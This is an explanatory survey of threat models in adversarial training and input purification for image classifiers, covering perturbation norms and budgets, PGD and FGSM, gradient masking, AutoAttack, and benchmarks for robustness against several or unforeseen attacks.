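# Choosing Which Attacks to Train Against: Threat Models in Adversarial Training and Purification

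## What a threat model is and where the defender sets it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known demonstration, in which adding a pattern too faint for a person to see made the classifier GoogLeNet label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon.

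Their explanation relies on simple arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker moves every value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The total shifts by ε × m × n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. An image has thousands of values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. The weakness remains after a decade of research. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that images perturbed with long-known methods still mislead commercial systems that answer questions about pictures.

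Defenders respond in two main ways. In adversarial training, they train the classifier on attacked images paired with the correct labels. In purification, they place a second network, called a purifier, in front of the classifier to clean each image first. Both approaches usually need attacked images for training, so the defender has to choose which attacks to use, and that choice largely determines what the finished defence can withstand.

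### The set of allowed inputs

A threat model records what the defender assumes about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In most image research, the attacker's goal is to make the model output any wrong label. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines the attacker's capabilities as a function N that maps each input x to a set N(x) of all the inputs the attacker may submit in place of x. This set always includes x itself.

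Researchers usually build N(x) from a norm, a measure of the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size they allow. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every value by up to ε, while an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget allows either many small changes or a few large ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

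A threat model should state separately what the attacker knows, because two attackers with the same N(x) can differ greatly in how well they exploit it. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each input value to increase the model's error. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep only small, replaceable secrets, such as random numbers generated anew for each input.

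Once the defender has fixed N, the adversarial risk of a classifier f measures how much damage the attacker can do:

risk(f, N) = E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

Here y is the correct label of x, the loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and E is the average over the images the classifier will receive. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, then 1 minus the risk is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so published robust accuracies give the accuracy under a particular attack, and the true figure may be lower.

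Norms are convenient but fit the real problem only roughly. They rest on the assumption that a small change does not alter an image's true class, which is not always true even at standard budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people also failed to label many of the attacked images that fooled the study's best CIFAR-10 network. Some inputs in N(x) are therefore invalid tests, because the attack has arguably changed what the picture shows. The sets also exclude many things an attacker could do, such as rotating an image. In malware detection, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the program still does its harm. Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, though robustness within them does not imply robustness to those attackers.

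### Adversarial training and the attack inside it

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial risk in place of the average loss, which turns training into a min-max problem:

min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x) of loss(f(x′; θ), y) ]

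The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network against it. At each step, the training program takes a batch of images and searches N(x) around each one for a version with a high loss. It then updates the weights on those versions, paired with the correct labels. At the next step it runs the attack again on the updated network, because perturbations that worked against the old weights may no longer work. The defender sets the threat model by choosing the norm and the budget for the inner search.

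Random changes of the same size are a poor substitute for this search because they mostly cancel out and seldom produce a hard example. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, and it misread 89.4% of the attacked images. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, while training with random noise that moved every pixel by the full budget reduced it only to 86.2%.

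Two search algorithms appear throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ loss(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the image, so every value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one moves the image back into the allowed set:

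new x′ = Π[ x′ + α · sign(∇ loss(f(x′), y)) ]

Π is the projection. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each value to within ε of its original and to the valid pixel range. PGD commonly starts from a random point near x.

FGSM and PGD with the same ε search the same threat model but differ in how thoroughly they search it. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the set of allowed inputs the attack space and the algorithm that looks for a bad one the attack procedure. A defence that withstands one procedure can fail against another in the same attack space. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used a one-step attack to train a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the classifier labelled 74.5% of one-step adversarial images correctly. Against a many-step version of the attack at the same budget,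 its accuracy fell to 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of a network with no adversarial training. The many-step attack found damaging images in the allowed set that the training attack had missed.

Mądry and colleagues saw a similar failure on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, and trained with PGD instead. Their network correctly labelled 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. This supports using PGD as the training attack, but does not prove that PGD finds the worst input in N(x).

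A larger N covers more attacks, but its main drawback is lower clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test inputs classified correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary ones. For the CIFAR-10 models that defend against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of an undefended network of the same or a related design. The most robust of them reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5% clean accuracy. Network size also limits how large N can be. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class.

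### A purifier in front of the classifier

A purifier leaves the classifier f unchanged and adds a function g before it, so the whole defence computes f(g(x)). Ideally, g returns a clean image almost unchanged and removes the attacker's changes from an attacked one. One way to train g is to perturb images and use each clean original as the target. The defender then sets the threat model by choosing those perturbations. If the classifier was itself adversarially trained, perhaps in another laboratory, the defence also includes a second threat model that the purifier's designer did not choose.

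The attacker's budget applies to the image that enters g. It does not limit how far the purifier's output can be from the original image, and a small change at the input can produce a larger one at the output. A fair test therefore attacks f(g(x)) as a single model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that when g is smooth, ordinary gradients through the combined network often suffice to defeat the defence. When g has no usable gradient, the attack runs g normally in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if g returned its input unchanged. This approximation works because g was built to change images very little. Against one ImageNet defence that processes images before classification, this kind of attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

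### How a defence can look stronger than it is

That defence seemed robust only because it hid the gradients that attacks use to find adversarial images, a flaw called gradient masking. The adversarial images still existed. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

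Masking also arises by accident. A defence may contain a step with no gradient, repeat a computation so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes, or add randomness that makes the gradient from one run a poor guide to the next. Purifiers are prone to all three problems. The standard way to attack a randomised defence is expectation over transformation, in which the attacker runs the defence many times on the same image and follows the average gradient.

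It is a sign of masking when a one-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random guessing finds adversarial images that gradient methods miss. It is also a sign when raising the budget does not raise the attacker's success, or when accuracy stays above zero even though the attacker may change the image without limit. These symptoms help catch a bad evaluation, but their absence is weak evidence of a good one. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, constructed a defence that shows none of them but still masks its gradients.

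*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that need no tuning, to make testing depend less on the tester's skill. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Of 49 non-random models from published papers, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than originally reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten percentage points. For random defences, the PGD attacks average 20 gradients at each step.

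Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. A stricter test is an adaptive attack, designed for a specific defence by someone who knows how the whole defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks to break thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such attacks could not be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to automate the work with language models in *AutoAdvExBench*, where the best system tested on real research code broke only 21% of the defences.

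### When the attacker does something else

So far, we have assumed that attackers stay inside the threat model under test, but they may not do so once a defence is in use. The source threat model S is the one the defender used in training, and the target threat model T is the one the attacker follows. Dai and colleagues (2022) call an attack foreseen if the set T(x) lies inside S(x) for essentially every input, written T ⊆ S. They call it unforeseen if T strictly contains S, written T ⊃ S, so that the attacker can do everything the defender prepared for and more.

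A foreseen attacker cannot cause a higher risk than the worst case over S, so a low risk under S carries over to T. This holds for the true worst case. The many-step attack that defeated Kurakin and colleagues' classifier was a foreseen attack under the definition, and it succeeded because training had never brought the worst case over S under control. With an unforeseen attack the inequality runs the other way: the risk under T is at least as high as under S, and S alone does not reveal how much higher. (Dai and colleagues do derive a bound on the difference, under further conditions on the features that the classifier computes.)

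The simplest example keeps the norm and changes the budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It stayed robust at that budget and every smaller one, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3. Defenders often do not know the attacker's budget in advance. For this problem, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a single network that takes the assumed budget as a setting. Even when that setting differed from the attacker's budget, the network did better on CIFAR-10 than networks each trained at a single budget.

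Often neither set contains the other, a case the two definitions don't cover. The standard CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, are an example. An image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker can also stay within the ℓ2 budget by changing a single value by 0.5, which is about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows.

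| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Within ℓ∞ budget 8/255? | Within ℓ2 budget 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | Yes | No |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| All 3,072 values move by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | Yes | Yes |

Bunzel calls the ℓ2 budget the weaker threat, and robust models do keep more of their accuracy under it, averaging 76.4% for those listed under ℓ2 and 53.4% for those listed under ℓ∞. But some perturbations within the ℓ2 budget exceed the ℓ∞ budget, so a defender who trains only at 8/255 in ℓ∞ gets no guarantee for the ℓ2 budget in the second row of the table.

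Enlarging the source set until it contains the other set is a poor remedy. An ℓ∞ budget would have to reach 0.5 to contain every ℓ2 change of size 0.5, and an attacker with that budget can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. For the ℓ2 set to contain the ℓ∞ set, its budget would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.74.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tests malware detectors against PGD, which changes every pixel of an image slightly, and MalGuise, which makes a few changes to a program while preserving its structure. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD. Training against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise, and quadrupling the PGD budget did not reliably improve the result.

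Many papers use "unforeseen" more loosely, for any attack absent from training. Dai and colleagues point to a defence whose training attack limited changes by a learned measure of how similar two images look to a person. Its designers then tested it on ℓ∞, ℓ2, recolouring and spatial attacks that it had not trained on, but the training threat model already allowed a large portion of the images these attacks could produce. Good results on such attacks are useful, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who goes beyond the source threat model. Interpreting an "unforeseen" result therefore requires checking how much the images allowed in testing overlap with those allowed in training.

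### Where labels enter

Attacked images are easy to make, while correct labels usually require people. A defence can use labels to train the classifier, to generate the perturbations, and to compute the loss that trains the defence itself. Standard adversarial training uses them for all three, but the distinction is easy to miss because the classifier is itself the defence. With a purifier, the three uses are separate.

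The classifier must learn its classes from labelled examples, but the defender does not have to supply them. For example, the defender can use a robust classifier that a laboratory has already trained and published.

FGSM and PGD as written above both need the correct label y, since they raise the loss on that label. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained and tested with FGSM scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. A one-step perturbation computed from the true label is so predictable that the networks had learned to infer the label from the perturbation. They called this effect label leaking and suggested using the network's predicted label instead. An attack can also avoid relying on a single label by pushing the network's full set of output probabilities as far as possible from its output on the clean image.

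As for the training loss, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, split adversarial risk into two parts:

risk(f, N) ≤ E[ loss(f(x), y) ] + E[ max over x′ in N(x) of loss(f(x′), f(x)) ]

The first term is the error on clean images and needs labels. The second, the smoothness loss, measures how often an attacker can change the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right, so it needs no labels. The second term is larger for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified about 13% of images before any attack and roughly another 41 percentage points under attack. Uesato and colleagues reduced the smoothness loss on unlabelled images, and also tried training on pseudo-labels, the guesses of an ordinary classifier trained on the few labelled images. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled,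 their approach reached 54.1% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 32.5% using the labelled images alone and 55.5% using labels for the whole set.

A purifier's loss can avoid class labels by comparing the cleaned image with the clean original. An attacked image with that original as its target, and no class label, is an unlabelled perturbation. Labels may still influence the purifier indirectly, because a perturbation made by attacking a classifier depends on what that classifier learned from labelled data.

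## Training against one attack or several

Most adversarial training for image classifiers uses a single attack, usually PGD within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. A defender considering more attacks needs to know how well training against one protects against others, and how much each added attack reduces accuracy and lengthens training.

### How ImageNet-UA tests a defence

The benchmark ImageNet-UA tests classifiers on "unforeseen" attacks, in the looser sense of attacks not used in their training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with six test attacks, four of them new (JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor). Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later expanded it to nineteen attacks, of which eighteen are new if the original four are counted. The paper on the expanded version kept the original title but also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen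 Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that redraws the image x according to a list of adjustable numbers δ. In Snow, δ sets the intensity of individual snowflakes, and in Elastic it sets how far each part of the picture shifts. The budget limits δ, not the change in pixel values, so the set of allowed inputs is

N(x) = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

where the norm is ℓ∞ or ℓ2, depending on the attack. The attacker knows the network's weights and uses PGD to find a damaging δ. Most of the damage comes from this search. An ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, labelled 55.2% of images correctly on average when δ was random, and 1.6% when PGD had chosen it.

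Eight core attacks determine the score. JPEG alters the compression coefficients used to rebuild an image, and Gabor covers the image with striped noise. Wood overlays concentric rings, Glitch shifts the colour channels within horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Pixel lowers the resolution block by block. The other two are Snow and Elastic. Defenders may use the remaining eleven attacks to tune their methods.

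The budgets of these attacks have no common unit, and the two versions of the benchmark handle this differently. In 2019, Kang and colleagues trained networks against each attack at a range of budgets, then picked the six budgets per attack at which the networks' accuracies best matched those for ℓ∞. A defence's score was its accuracy as a percentage of those networks' accuracy, so a score of 100 meant that it did as well as a network trained on that attack.

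Kaufmann and colleagues instead fixed a low, a medium and a high size for each attack. Their main score, UA2, is a plain average of accuracies at the medium size:

UA2 = (1/8) × sum over the eight core attacks of accuracy under that attack

UA2 is easier to interpret, but an attack that defeats every defence lowers every score, and UA2 doesn't adjust for differences in difficulty between the attacks' medium sizes. To check that attacked images remain recognisable, the researchers showed each image to four paid raters and took the majority answer. The raters identified 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones. For the Glitch attack, they identified only 80.2% of images and marked 16.0% as corrupted or ambiguous.

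### How far ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training carry over

The cleanest comparison uses three ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training attack. All figures are percentages of ImageNet test images classified correctly.

| Test attack | No adversarial training | Trained on ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | Trained on ℓ2, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
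| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Average of the eight (UA2) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

A little protection carries over to other attacks. The ℓ∞ network lost more than 21 points of clean accuracy and gained about 8 points on the eight attacks. It scored 38.9% against the kind of attack it was trained on, with perturbations half as large as those used in training. Kaleidoscope and Gabor defeated both defences almost completely.

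Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that ℓ2 training makes a stronger baseline than the more common ℓ∞ training, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞ network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2 network 10.2%. ℓ2 training likely does better against JPEG because the cosine transform inside JPEG acts much like a rotation of the image's coordinates. Rotation preserves ℓ2 sizes but not ℓ∞ sizes, so a bounded change to the JPEG coefficients resembles an ℓ2 perturbation more than an ℓ∞ one. If so, the JPEG result reflects similarity between the training and test attacks more than any general strength of ℓ2 training.

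Other design choices mattered as much as the norm. A vision transformer trained on ℓ∞ at 4/255 scored 25.8% on the benchmark with 76.8% clean accuracy, both far higher than either ResNet-50 defence achieved. On the benchmark's CIFAR-10 counterpart, training on ℓ∞ at 8/255 gave 41.5%, and on ℓ2 at a budget of 1, 45.8%. Networks trained with half those budgets on a set of generated images a thousand times larger scored 51.5% with ℓ∞ and 51.2% with ℓ2, so ℓ2 no longer had an advantage. Adding PixMix, which blends training images with patterned pictures, to ℓ∞ training raised another network's score from 41.4% to 47.4% and its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

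DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, has the highest UA2 on ImageNet, 27.7%. Under ordinary PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, it kept 15.3% accuracy, but the two PGD variants from AutoAttack reduced that to 0.0%, even at half the budget. The eight core attacks behind UA2 also use ordinary PGD, so a stronger search might lower the 27.7% too.

Training with a larger ℓ∞ budget can worsen results on other attacks. Kang and colleagues trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet at increasing ℓ∞ budgets. Between 4/255 and 16/255, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while the average over the six test attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. At 32/255, that average fell further to 31.8. Testing only against ℓ∞ would have led to choosing the network trained at 16/255, although those trained at 4/255 and 8/255 did better on the other attacks.

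### When robustness to one attack excludes robustness to another

The obvious remedy is to put the missing attacks into training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this can fail however well the training goes. Their proof uses an artificial classification task with two labels:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
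- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀, which is at least 1/2, and equals −y otherwise.
- There are d weak features, x₁ to x_d, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a positive constant α.

If d = 10,000 and α = 3, then η = 0.03. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, because its mean is tiny compared with its standard deviation. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier can therefore rely on x₀ or on the sum.

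The two options have opposite weaknesses. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can hardly affect x₀, which has size 1, but can shift the sum by 600 and reverse its sign by moving every weak feature by 0.06. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can use all of it to turn x₀ from 1 into −1, but can change the sum by at most 2.

A cleverer classifier might seem able to combine both sources of evidence. The proof rules this out by looking at inputs whose strong feature follows the distribution for label +1 and whose weak features follow the distribution for −1. The ℓ∞ attacker produces such inputs from examples labelled +1, by shifting the weak features. The ℓ1 attacker produces them from examples labelled −1, by reversing the strong feature. The resulting inputs have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell which attack produced them. If a classifier answers +1 on a share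 p of them, it is right on a share p of the ℓ∞-attacked examples and on 1 − p of the ℓ1-attacked ones. The same argument applies with the signs exchanged. Because the labels are equally common, it follows that

accuracy under this ℓ∞ attack + accuracy under this ℓ1 attack = 1

Stronger attacks within the same budgets cannot raise the total, so average accuracy across the two threat models is at most 50%. A classifier can reach 50% by always giving the same answer. If an attacker picks the more damaging perturbation for each input, accuracy is no higher than this average.

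The result requires each budget to be large enough to make one group of features look exactly as it would under the opposite label. The proof also assumes that the two groups are independent given the label. Tramèr and Boneh found other settings of the same task in which a non-linear classifier can resist both attackers. They also proved that robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to small rotations or shifts of a picture are nearly mutually exclusive. A spatial attacker can hide the strong feature among the weak ones by moving it to one of N positions, and the average error is then at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

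The proof does not apply to real photographs, and Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data. Their CIFAR-10 experiment shows a milder conflict. With budgets of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in ℓ1, a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks reached 71.0% accuracy against them, and one trained only on ℓ1 attacks reached 66.2%. A single network trained on both reached 65.7% and 62.5%, respectively. Those two accuracies add up to 128%, well above the 100% limit in the artificial task, but they are 5.3 and 3.7 points below those of the networks trained on one attack. The experiment does not show whether this gap comes from a limit in the data or a shortcoming of the training.

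### Training rules for several attacks

A defender facing several threat models N₁ to Nₙ has to decide how to include the attacks in the training loss. Tramèr and Boneh tested two rules that both start by running every attack on every training image.

Under the average rule, the network trains on all n attacked versions of the image and minimises their mean loss. This suits a defender who wants good accuracy against each attack separately. Under the worst-case rule, the network trains only on the version with the highest loss. This matches an attacker who may choose any perturbation that lies in at least one of the sets, that is, in their union. Robust accuracy on the union counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it.

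Both rules run their attacks separately. The ℓ∞ attack never makes use of a promising direction that the ℓ2 attack has found, and the reverse. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate attacks with a single one, which they call multi steepest descent. It builds up one perturbation δ, starting from zero, and repeats three operations:

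1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
2. For each norm, take a step from δ in the direction that raises the loss fastest for that norm, then project the result back into that norm's budget.
3. Compute the loss for each of these candidates and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.

The ℓ∞ step is the usual PGD step. The ℓ2 step follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length. A pure ℓ1 step would change only the value with the largest gradient, which is very slow, so the program changes 5 to 20 values at a time. The perturbation may switch norms at any step, but it always ends inside at least one budget.

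Maini and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. All the networks were ResNet-18s. They tested the networks on the first 1,000 test images with many attacks per norm, most of them restarted ten times.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
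| ℓ1 only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, worst-case rule | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, average rule | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

The worst-case rule had lower accuracy on the union than the average rule, even though it optimizes that accuracy directly. On handwritten digits, the worst-case rule did better. For both rules, Maini and colleagues had to reduce the ℓ2 training budget to 0.3 to keep the attacks in balance and get the best results on CIFAR-10. Multi steepest descent needed no such change, and its accuracy under ℓ∞ was only 2.7 points lower than that of the network trained on ℓ∞ alone.

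Maini and colleagues also trained a larger network for the budgets that Tramèr and Boneh used. It reached 66.8% under ℓ∞, 65.3% under ℓ1 and 63.2% on the union, compared with 61.1% on the union for the earlier worst-case network. The gain suggests that better training can remove part of the apparent conflict between the norms, but the two networks were not tested in the same way. Tramèr and Boneh restarted their main attacks 20 times on CIFAR-10, while Maini and colleagues attacked theirs without repeated restarts, and elsewhere they found that ten restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10%. The 6.4-point lead over the average rule in the table is better evidence, because all networks there faced the same tests.

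The average and worst-case rules take roughly n times as much computation as training on a single attack. In the CIFAR-10 runs above, they used 40 gradient steps for ℓ∞ and 50 each for ℓ2 and ℓ1, or 140 per image in each pass through the data. Multi steepest descent used 50, because all three norms share the gradient at the current δ. It also computes a loss for each candidate at every step, so it saves less computation than those counts suggest. Madaan, Shin and Hwang avoided most of the extra attack computation by picking one attack at random for each training image. They combined this with meta-noise generation, in which a network learns to generate useful noise.

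### False robustness and combined attacks

The ℓ1-only row in the table shows why networks should also be tested against attacks they weren't trained on. That network withstood the PGD attack used in its training on 69.1% of images, but the other ℓ1 attacks reduced that to 7.9%. Multi-attack training is prone to this sort of gradient masking, and the clearest case is on handwritten digits.

On digits, Tramèr and Boneh obtained 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, using networks each trained on one attack. A single network trained on all three reached only 52.4% on their union. Part of the reason is that its first layer learned filters that output nothing until a pixel exceeds 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget. Most pixels in these images are black, with value 0, so an ℓ∞ attacker cannot activate the filters there. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can activate them by concentrating the change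 on a few pixels, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD cannot use it to choose which pixels to change.

The filters therefore stop PGD but not attacks that work without gradients. A network trained only on ℓ∞ kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 14.0% under an ℓ2 attack that uses no gradients. During training, such a filter seems to protect against all three norms, because the training attacks all follow gradients. Maini and colleagues found the same filters in networks trained with the average and worst-case rules. Multi steepest descent produced fewer of them and reached 58.4% accuracy on the union, against 42.1% for the worst-case rule. It was also easier to tune. Around 40% of the settings they tried gave more than 50% accuracy on a smaller set of test attacks, while only 10% of the settings for the worst-case rule gave more than 40%. A defender who adds attacks to the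 training list should therefore also test with attacks that need no gradients.

Training against several attacks individually leaves out their combinations. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split the perturbation budget between two attacks, for instance by applying a smaller rotation and then weaker ℓ∞ noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both attacks kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of them for each image, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This agrees with their proof that, for a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded perturbations is no more effective than using the better one alone. The proof does not cover rotations, because they do not simply add to the pixels.

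### Ranking defences over 180 attacks

The experiments so far each use a few attacks at a few strengths. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers on nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The types are one attack under each of the three norms, two attacks on JPEG coefficients, two that displace pixels, one that shifts colours, and one limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. None of the classifiers had been trained on all nine types.

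To compare attacks of unequal difficulty, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each attack at each strength and used its accuracy as a reference. A defence's score against that attack is

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (accuracy of the defence ÷ accuracy of the reference network)

One ranking averages this ratio over all attacks and strengths, with the unattacked images as an extra case. The other uses the lowest ratio. The top of the average ranking in 2023 was:

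| Training attacks | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, with meta-noise generation | Yes | 88.87 | 67.76 |
| ℓ2 only | One million synthetic images | 91.79 | 65.44 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, with meta-noise generation | No | 81.45 | 63.54 |

A network trained on one attack with a million extra images thus beat one trained on three attacks without them, and was ten points more accurate on clean images, so the extra data helped more than the extra attacks. This fits an observation by Tramèr and Boneh, whose multi-attack networks on CIFAR-10 reached 100% accuracy on the training images but far less on new ones. More training images can help narrow such a gap, but adding attacks on the same images may not.

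Scores in the worst-case ranking were much lower. The best was 3.30 out of 100, from a network trained on the learned similarity measure (perceptual adversarial training). Every defence therefore did worse under at least one attack than random guessing, which gets 10% right on ten classes. The networks with the best worst-case scores also had the lowest clean accuracy.

This ranking is a severe test. The strongest ℓ∞ attacks have a budget close to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, and the ℓ2 budget goes up to 2.5, five times the usual 0.5. Each reference network had trained at such strengths, but no classifier on the list had. The type of attack also contributed to the poor scores, and attacks that displace pixels were the hardest overall. On Elastic, a network trained on ℓ∞ alone, rather than one trained on three norms, had the best average ratio of any defence, at 38.48. When Dai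 and colleagues followed one network through training, its average score generally rose while its worst-case score fell, and Elastic alone caused the fall.

The benchmark has two limitations. To save time, it tests the three norms with two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack and omits the gradient-free one, although gradient masking is a known problem for networks trained on several norms. It also excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, which rules out many purifiers.

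### What each added attack brings and costs

Training against several attacks greatly improves robustness to those attacks. Compared with training on ℓ∞ alone, Maini and colleagues' multi steepest descent network gained 31.4 points on the union of three norms and lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.7 points under ℓ∞. Compared with training on ℓ2 alone, it gained 19.5 points on the union but lost 9.1 points of clean accuracy. The clean accuracy lost by adding another attack therefore depends on which attacks the defender already trains against. ℓ2 training at a budget of 0.5 is mild, and a defender who adds ℓ∞ at a budget of 0.03 incurs most of the clean accuracy loss usual for ℓ∞ training.

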